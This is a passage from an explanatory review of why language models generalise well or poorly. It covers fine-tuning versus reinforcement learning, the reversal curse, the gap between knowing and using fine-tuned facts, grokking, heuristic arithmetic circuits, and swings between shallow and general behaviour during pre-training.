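| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

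The number game in the last row, Countdown, is almost the same as the card game that Chu and colleagues used: the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Fine-tuning on it made the model better at programming and science, presumably because the solutions demonstrated how to search, back up and check. So the game itself can't explain why fine-tuning failed to generalise in the earlier study.

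The two studies also differed in their models, training answers and tests. Chu and colleagues trained an older model on answers without long reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that the strength of the model matters a lot. On the same mathematical data, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, despite writing long answers. Chu and colleagues changed a rule that had held throughout training and tested whether the model would follow the new one, while Ren and colleagues tested whether skill at mathematics helped in other subjects. A model could pass the second test and still fail the first, for example by continuing to count a king as 10 after the rule changed.

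Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same model and problems, for the same number of updates, and the fine-tuned model scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't conclude that fine-tuning is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation. Fine-tuning also had the advantage of a larger model's solutions to learn from.

Other evidence still favours reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning in some settings. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with each method on questions about what a character believes, then tested them on harder questions about what one character thinks another believes. The two methods did about equally well on the kind of question used in training (95% and 93%), but on the harder questions reinforcement learning scored 74%, against 65% for fine-tuning. *Why Does RL Generalize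 Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), likewise suggests that poor results may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from any inherent limit of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can produce a narrow skill or a broad one, so it is too simple to say that fine-tuned models just memorise. The result depends on what the examples demonstrate, how long training lasts and what the model could already do. We could not predict it from a list of the subjects in the training data.

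### Learning from less

Even if coverage and the choice of tasks explained every gap, we would still want to know why models need so much more coverage than people seem to. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifteen years would read about 650 million words, less than a ten-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Sutskever considers the most fundamental problem to be that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He says a fifteen-year-old knows far less than a model but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. One objection is that evolution has already done much of the training for people, and he accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they could already recognise cars at five.

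He doesn't think it works for mathematics and programming, though. Our ancestors did neither, so evolution can't have prepared us for them specifically. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, they must have a better general method of learning. He told Patel that he has views on what the method is but can't discuss them, so there is no proposal for others to test.

Sutskever's argument is serious, but evolution may have contributed more than he allows. Programming is new, but it draws on older abilities: language, planning and a sense of space. Sutskever suggests that people learn to drive so quickly because they can feel how badly they are doing, without waiting for a teacher or a final score, and that evolution built some of this sense into our emotions. If so, people's better method of learning is itself partly inherited, which makes his distinction between that method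 and what evolution provides less clear.

The comparison also isn't like for like. People learn from sight, touch and constant feedback as well as from words, and Ng mentions continuous feedback and better handling of non-text input as possible reasons for people's advantage. Models use their trillions of tokens to learn something about nearly every subject and dozens of languages, a much wider range than any fifteen-year-old tries to learn. Patel suggested that pre-training might amount to 10,000 hours of practice in everything at once. The gap might be much smaller if measured per skill, but nobody has a good way to count skills. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case the brain would have much more computing power than it appears to.

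Perhaps the best reason not to blame the learning method for poor generalisation is that its results seem to improve with scale. In Anthropic's comparison, larger models drew on texts with related ideas, while smaller ones drew on texts with the same words. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, stronger models gained more from identical data. The basic learning method was the same within each comparison, so a method that generalises badly in a small model may do better in a large one. Large models can also learn quickly during a task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median human player on nearly every level. It needed an enormous amount of training beforehand, but one could argue that evolution prepared people in a similar way.

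Today's largest models are still uneven, so none of this shows that Sutskever is wrong. Ng still expects the piecemeal approach to keep producing rapid progress, as developers find weaknesses and add data or practice for each. That should work for weaknesses that developers notice and have the resources to fix, but elsewhere a model's performance depends on how well it generalises.

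## Why can a model learn a fact and fail to use it?

Developers often try to fix a language model's weakness by adding training data about it. This only helps if the model can use what it learns, and a model can repeat a new fact whenever asked but still fail a question that depends on it. These failures are easier to study than most because an experimenter can invent the fact and so know exactly what the model was taught about it.

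### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. When it learned facts with the name first, it also failed to produce the name from the description, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Rewording each fact thirty times didn't help, nor did adding other facts in both orders or changing the size of the model.

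"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in the training data. The figures are also from 2023, and newer models may well answer most of these questions.

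A training step on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Answering the reverse question requires A to be probable after B, which that step does not reward. "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings of tokens, so a model can give one a high probability and the other a low one. A person would infer the second from the first, but the training step does not require any inference.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on 39,800 sequences, nearly all of them facts that appeared in both directions, and held back the reverse of 200 facts. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near zero on those 200 reversals. Methods that blank out part of a fact and train the model to restore it scored 99.5% to 100%. When the training never blanked out the entity that the reverse question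 asks for, the score fell to zero.

They also looked at what the successful models had learned. If a model stored one fact that it could read in both directions, its activations for "A is B" and "B is A" should be recognisably related. These activations were far apart, and a probe could not reliably detect whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. Training had apparently fixed the behaviour, but the models seemed to have stored the reverse as a separate entry. The probe could only detect linear relationships, so a more complicated link is possible.

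Changes to the training data can also help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversals. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a different data recipe to raise a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50%. This is evidence against the view that models that write from left to right can't learn reversals. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text also fail at some reversals, and distinguishes between a fact being available in a model and being reachable from a particular question.

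### Learning from the prompt and learning by fine-tuning

Models have little trouble inferring "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions in both cases.

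In the reversal study, the model almost always reversed facts about invented celebrities correctly when they were in the prompt, and almost always got them wrong when it had learned them through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence. One plausible reason for the difference is that the prompt contains both halves of a fact, so the model can start from either, whereas it has to retrieve a fact in its weights from whatever the question mentions.

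The prompt did not always have an advantage over fine-tuning. Its advantage was smaller for sentences about nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model worse at using its prompt. On some questions, a smaller version of the model did better after fine-tuning than with the facts in its prompt. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can infer in more than one way that an eagle is a bird.

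Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by using the model's stronger ability to learn from its prompt. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity questions, and sometimes better on others. This method requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so it is a good baseline for judging methods that use such knowledge. But the inferences have to be made before training, and a thousand facts can be combined in about half a million pairs, so somebody has to choose which consequences to write out.

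Varied wording also matters in pre-training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised invented biographies with over 99% accuracy, then learned to answer questions about half of the people. It answered almost none of the questions about the other half correctly, even after training on each biography 1,350 times in the same wording. Pre-training on several versions of each biography improved its answers.

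### The parts that store a fact and the parts that use it

Fine-tuned models do draw some conclusions from the facts they learn. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes an account of when models can make such inferences.

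A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token and passes them on. In their account, three groups of components in these layers must work together. Informative components store the new fact, so that "John Doe" leads to "Tokyo". Upstream components turn the words of the question into activations that the informative components respond to. Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning mainly has to change the informative components, because the model already has the others from pre-training.

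To find the informative components, they ask how much the correct answer would gain if one component C received its fine-tuned weights and the rest of the model kept its old ones:

I(C) = R(with C's new weights) − R(with all the old weights)

R can be the log-probability of the correct answer. The researchers estimated this score from gradients for each component of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The results suggested that where a fact is stored determines how the model can use it. For the question about John Doe's city, the model needs the new fact first and an old one (Tokyo's language) afterwards, so the new fact should be in an early or middle layer. If the new fact is instead "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the question is who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, the model needs the old fact (the temple is in Tokyo) first, so the new one should be in a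 late layer.

They tested this by freezing some layers so that fine-tuning could store the facts only in the others. The table shows where the model ranked the correct answer, on average, among about twenty options, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5.

| Frozen layers | New fact needed first (language question) | New fact needed second (mayor question) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
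| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the facts perfectly, so a test of recall would not have distinguished models that could use the fact in one kind of question, in the other, or in both. *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, an early draft, also reports restoring the original weights of some layers after fine-tuning. Restoring the first 24 layers damaged both the model's recall and its ability to draw conclusions from the facts. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had relied on those layers, and that freezing them beforehand had forced it to store the facts elsewhere.

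The account also predicts that a model should learn to extract consequences when it trains on a consequence of a fact it has already learned, because it can then use the fact to predict the text. If the consequence comes first, the model can only memorise it. Feng and colleagues tested this with two invented relations, "dax" and "wug". They paired each city with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger", and trained copies of a model on the same sentences in different orders. All the copies learned the sentences and then learned "dax" facts about new people, but the copy that had trained on the implications first was much worse at inferring those people's animals. Three other models gave similar results.

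A further experiment transferred the ability between models by taking the change in weights from the stage when one model learned the implications and adding it to a copy that had learned different "dax" facts. The average position of the right animal for those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts improved it only to 8.38. The transferred change must therefore have contained something like a method for getting from a city to its animal, although it also carried over some memorised answers.

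This is good evidence that an account of a model's mechanisms can predict something useful about training, but the account is incomplete. The copy that saw the implications first still generalised slightly, which Feng and colleagues can't explain. The effects also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and appeared mainly at the rates where the models drew conclusions most reliably.

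### The knowing–using gap

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a model to use two new facts at once. They chose facts from a biomedical and an academic database so that, before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most about 6% of questions about them. They then fine-tuned the models on single facts, phrased as questions and answers.

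For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A chaining question combines these facts by asking which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. An intersection question asks what two things have in common. The model learned separately that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that it carries Propiolactone, and has to say which protein carries both.

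They measured the gap between knowing and using a fact in two ways:

ΔA = A_mem − A_gen

ΔT = T_gen − T_mem

ΔA is the gap at the end of training between accuracy on the memorised facts and accuracy on the questions that combine them. ΔT is the number of passes through the training data between memorising the facts and answering those questions reliably. When Qwen-2.5-3B learned only the facts behind a single question, it took 10.9 passes on average to memorise them. In the runs where it learned to answer the chaining question reliably, it took 16.9. By the end of training it had memorised all the facts but got only 32% of the chaining questions right. These runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Training all the weights raised Qwen's score to 61%, but the two Llama models tested this way stayed at about 30%.

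The gap was wider when a model learned a thousand facts together, which is closer to how a developer would update it. Chaining accuracy was then between 5% and 18%, even in the larger models. *From Style to Facts* (2025) reports that models have difficulty using fine-tuned facts in multi-step reasoning even after training on similar examples, so the unfamiliar form of the question is probably not the whole explanation. Intersection questions were much easier, perhaps because the model can answer them without combining facts. In the example above, the answer is ALB, which is also the answer the model learned for each drug alone.

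### Copying activations from one layer to another

To find out where the unused facts were, Dai and colleagues developed self-patching, a form of activation patching. They run the fine-tuned model on a chaining question and save its activations for the question's starting entity ("embryo" in the example) at one layer, say layer 27. Then they rerun the model on the same question, replacing the activations for "embryo" at another layer, say layer 18, with the saved ones. If a wrong answer becomes right, the model must have had the information it needed, because the patch adds nothing from outside.

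Repeating this for every pair of Qwen-2.5-3B's 36 layers gives a map of 36 × 36 = 1,296 cells. The diagonal shows the model's ordinary performance, since copying a layer onto itself changes nothing.

They drew such maps at many points during training. Before the model had memorised a fact, patching hardly ever helped. Around the time of memorisation, cells away from the diagonal began to give the right answer, and the successful region then grew. If it reached the diagonal, the model could answer without help. In the runs where the model eventually answered without help, at least one patch fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of cases for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 63% for Qwen-2.5-7B, while the unpatched models were right in 12% and 5% of cases at that point.

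In the other runs, the region stopped growing before it reached the diagonal. According to Dai and colleagues, this happens because once the model gives the memorised answer a probability near 1, the error and the gradient are both near zero, so further training barely changes the weights.

The most effective patches copied activations from early or late layers into middle ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that are sufficient for direct recall, but the computation that combines facts happens in middle layers and doesn't receive them. The table shows how much patching recovered in the two largest models.

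| Model and facts | Memorised | Chaining | Chaining, patched | Intersection | Intersection, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The patched scores are upper bounds, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and nobody could choose the right pair without already knowing the answer. Trying many pairs also makes it more likely that one gives the right answer by chance. Dai and colleagues checked for this by inserting activations from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen-2.5-7B's chaining score only from 12.4% to 19.4%. But they inserted each activation only at the layer it came from,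 so the control had far fewer attempts than the real patches.

A more convincing check copies the entity's activations from the simple question used in training into the chaining question. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the pairs of layers that worked were largely the same as before (the two maps had a correlation of 0.80). This suggests that the patches move something the model learned from the fact itself.

These improvements still don't prove that the fact was in the wrong place. When activations from layer 27 are copied back into layer 18, they pass through the layers in between a second time, and the model may benefit from the extra computation. That can't explain why copying from early layers to later ones also helps, since those patches skip layers. But an intervention can improve an answer without fixing what caused the failure.

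Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to reason in two written steps raised its chaining score to 39.0% without any patching. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 13.2% with the same instruction. Writing down the intermediate protein puts it in the prompt for the next step, and models use facts in the prompt more easily. Larger models may therefore avoid much of the problem when they can reason in writing, although the instruction also made intersection answers worse.

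### Training the layers to agree

Dai and colleagues then turned their diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. It adds a term to the usual error that pulls the entity's activations in a middle layer towards those in a later one:

L = −ln p(answer) + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid and h_late are the activations halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. The method treats h_late as fixed, so only the middle layer and those before it change to reduce the difference between the two. The extra term doesn't disappear when the model has memorised the answer, so it can keep changing the weights after ordinary training has stalled. The method needs no examples of chaining questions, and the finished model runs without patches.

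The table gives chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts with λ = 1, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the upper bound from patching.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra term | Upper bound from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% | 40.4% |

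The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve paired runs, with little or no loss of memorised facts. It nearly doubled the Qwen models' scores, but even the best model got more than four in five chaining questions wrong. Dai and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It has not yet been compared with the obvious alternative of writing out some of the consequences and training on them, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

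The pilot runs on Qwen-2.5-3B give the diagnosis mixed support. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 10.2%, and pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised this to 15.3%. Applying the pull to the words just before the entity gave only 10.1%, and aligning two late layers gave 11.7%, so the choice of words and layers matters, which supports the diagnosis. But pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, and this opposite pull should not have worked just as well if the gain came from bringing late information into earlier layers. Early layers may hold useful information too, as the patching maps suggest, but then the diagnosis fits either result and the gain is weaker evidence for it. Making the layers more alike may help for some other reason.

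All these models are small by current standards and cover a narrow range of sizes, which makes it hard to predict from them how the leading models would behave. The largest in the patching experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the largest trained with the new method has 3 billion. Size helped somewhat on the biomedical facts, where the Llama models' chaining accuracy rose from 10.2% at 1 billion parameters to 18.2% at 8 billion, but not on the academic ones, where it fell from 8.2% to 7.2%.

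### Which facts a model can build on

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) experimented with models of up to 27 billion parameters to see whether one can tell before fine-tuning which knowledge will be useful. They distinguish active facts, which a model can use to learn something new, from inert facts, which it can only recall.

They started from relations that models already know, such as the continent of each place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the models on the labels for some of the places, such as "crab" for Paris, without mentioning continents. Then they asked for the labels of places they had left out. A model that labels Munich "crab" must have used its existing knowledge that Munich and Paris have something in common.

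Before the fine-tuning, they trained a simple probe to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations for each place. The probe's accuracy predicted how well the new labels would generalise, with a correlation across 70 relations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of the eleven models. The model's own accuracy on the original question correlated less strongly (0.63 to 0.74). The probe remained a good predictor (0.70 to 0.82) after they controlled for that accuracy, the number of examples, the number of possible answers, and how common the names are in pre-training text.

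The models' mistakes also partly matched the probe's answers. If a model gave Munich the label for Asia, Asia was more likely to be among the probe's top three answers for Munich than among the model's own. The probe's top three accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled, so most mistakes had some other source.

These results concern knowledge from pre-training, while Dai and colleagues studied facts that a model had just learned, so the two failures may have different causes. In both cases, a model could recall facts that it could not build on, and its activations held information about this failure that a test of recall would miss. Mehri and Schütze measured how readable each relation was but did not change its readability, so a developer would still need to know whether making a relation easier to read also makes it easier to build on.

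## Why do models switch between shallow patterns and general rules?

The rule a network uses can change during training even while its score on the training data stays the same. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network switches late in training from memorised answers to a general rule. During pre-training, some language models instead go back and forth between shallow patterns and general rules, even after trillions of tokens, and nobody has yet traced the cause inside the network.

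### From memorising to computing

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2021, in networks trained on small mathematical tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changed inside a network trained on one such task, addition modulo 113. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

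The finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Let w be the angle for one unit. The network turns a and b into sines and cosines and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

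s(c) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

To check this by hand, take a clock face, where one hour is 30°, and add 8 and 7. The angles are 240° and 210°, so

cos(sum) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(sum) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

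The score for hour c is therefore sin(30° × c). It is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for c = 2 and c = 4, and −1 for c = 9. Hour 3 scores highest, which is correct because 15 − 12 = 3.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours, 1 against 0.998. The network uses five circles and adds up the scores. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps around, depending on the circle, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the numbers on either side of it about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

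Once they knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. One of their measures was the network's error on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm. This error began to rise after about 1,400 passes, and the circuit formed gradually until it was in place by 9,400. The ordinary training and test errors hardly moved in that time. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, the training procedure's penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

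Researchers have to understand the final algorithm before they can track it with these measures, and the measures couldn't predict when the jump would come. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which such measures have worked most completely.

### Why the general rule wins

A network that has memorised every training answer seems to have nothing left to learn, so it isn't obvious why it should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by the cost of weights. With weight decay, training minimises

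L_total = L + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

where L is the usual error on the training answers, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, L can fall further if the network becomes more confident. A circuit can produce more confident answers by using larger weights, but the second term penalises this. A circuit that gets the same confidence from smaller weights is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight towards it. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

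However, the general circuit is not always more efficient. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example added to the training data, while a circuit that performs the addition can handle new examples with the same weights. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for small datasets and computing the answer more efficient for large ones, with a critical size at which the two are equally efficient.

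Varma and colleagues used this to predict two behaviours that nobody had reported. The first, which they called ungrokking, is that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it then trains on a dataset below the critical size. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the drop came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The second is that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size could end up with a mixture of the two circuits. In 200 runs with datasets of about that size, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new pairs, such as 83%.

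These successful predictions make it a better explanation than most in this field, but it is incomplete. Grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues suspect that something else in training then has a similar effect. Small changes to the set-up also matter a lot. Pearce and colleagues found that a network only memorises with a little weight decay, groks with more, generalises straight away with still more, and learns nothing with too much. With some settings, a network generalised, then memorised, then generalised again.

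The explanation also requires that no circuits fall between the memorising ones and the general ones, or the network would improve gradually. Varma and colleagues don't expect such a clear gap in realistic settings, where a model needs many circuits for many skills.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models do arithmetic in a way that falls between shallow patterns and general rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, the largest being Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on problems such as 226 − 68. Each answer fit into one token, so the models could not write out any steps. Using activation patching, the researchers found that about 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, were enough to get the answers right.

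Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder or pattern of digits. Each adds a little to the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The rules also apply to problems that the model has never seen, so this isn't memorisation, but it isn't the method taught in school either.

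They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that implement one rule. Accuracy, which had averaged 95%, fell by about 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Since several rules support each answer, a model can often answer correctly without one of them. When a model got a problem wrong, the rules gave the right answer weaker support, even though slightly more rules applied on average than when it got a problem right.

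Nikankin and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from when it first became good at arithmetic to the end of pre-training. They found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced. The model acquired its final set of rules gradually, and at each checkpoint the ones it already had accounted for most of its arithmetic ability. So the model improved at arithmetic without anything like grokking.

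*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a competing account, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as the tiny network does. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The two accounts are probably more similar than they sound, because a neuron that responds to every answer with a certain remainder is itself periodic. Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines the rough size of a sum with its last digit, which also looks like a combination of partial rules.

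Models often solve a problem in one format, such as symbols, a word problem or computer code, but fail the same problem in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, identified the important neurons for each format separately in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found a core set shared across the formats. When a model had solved a problem in one format and failed it in another, they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction.

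They conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit, which it sometimes fails to activate properly. The shared neurons are good evidence for this, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they seem. The copied activations came from a run on the same two numbers, and from layers where the answer can already be decoded with a probe, so they may have just transferred the finished answer. The repairs therefore don't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

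Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the largest models, but their mistakes give some clues. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro (without code), 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. In one, the model lined up the numbers wrongly, as if one had extra zeros on the end. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

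The carrying errors were roughly independent. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of columns in a random sum are borderline, so with p = 1% a model would avoid these errors in only 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83% of sums of 100-digit numbers. Alignment depended partly on how the model divides text into tokens. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A model that reliably followed the school method would not show either pattern. However, we can't tell from these results whether the models used a bag of heuristics or made slips in carrying out an algorithm, and newer models may well do much better.

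### Hopping back and forth in pre-training

A model can also fail to use arithmetic that it can do, as in the puzzle from Wen and colleagues where the answers to the sums rise by one. They used this and five other tests to track models through pre-training. In each test, a shallow pattern and a general rule give different answers. The table shows an example from each test.

| What the prompt contains | Question | Shallow answer | General answer |
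|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels reversed | Label for "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Statements that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| No examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
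| About 90 facts that fit Hitler but don't name him | Who is your doctor? | No fixed answer | Theo Morell |

Wen and colleagues ran the tests on OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers have released all the training data and many checkpoints. The models went back and forth between shallow and general answers throughout pre-training, rather than gradually moving from shallow to general as one would expect. The researchers call this mode-hopping.

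The most dramatic example is the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on the rising sums. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of its pre-training up to the last checkpoints tested. The score depends on whether the model gave a higher probability to the general answer or the shallow one. A score of 0% therefore means that the model gave continuing the count the higher probability every time, though it may still have been able to subtract.

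The other tests showed similar swings. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model could name Hitler from the list of facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him jumped between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The effects of fine-tuning also varied between checkpoints. After fine-tuning on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, some checkpoints described what the function did much better than others. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints give worse answers to everyday questions and others slightly safer.

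### What could explain the swings

Wen and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations for the swings. The models' scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems and general knowledge, were steady over the same period, which suggests the models were not generally unstable. The swings also appeared in the difference in probability between the two answers, so they do not seem to result only from scoring answers as right or wrong, which can turn a tiny change in probability into a large change in accuracy.

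The models had also trained for long enough, between 9 and 90 times as long as the Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends for their size. The developers had shuffled the data, and Wen and colleagues left out the later stages of training, when the mix of data changes.

The last possibility was that the weights jitter from one training step to the next. To test this, the researchers trained a checkpoint of the larger OLMo 3 for one more step. The probabilities hardly changed, even with a very large step. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, a standard way to smooth out jitter, reduced the swings but did not remove them. This is good evidence that the swings are real, but it doesn't show what builds up over the many steps between two checkpoints.

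Their own explanation is that circuits compete for limited capacity. A model learns shallow circuits early, general ones have to compete with them, and the data in each stretch of pre-training may decide which win. This is still a hypothesis, because all the evidence for mode-hopping comes from the models' answers and probabilities. Nanda and colleagues found competing circuits in a tiny network and watched one displace another, but nobody has yet done the same for mode-hopping.

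Ungrokking makes the idea more plausible, since it shows that a change in the data can bring a memorised solution back. But a network ungroks when it trains repeatedly on too few examples, whereas OLMo 3 kept getting new text. And if the developers shuffled the data well, one stretch of 20 billion tokens should be much like the next, so it is hard to see how the data could take a model from 81% to 0%. Small differences might be enough if the two circuits were almost evenly matched.

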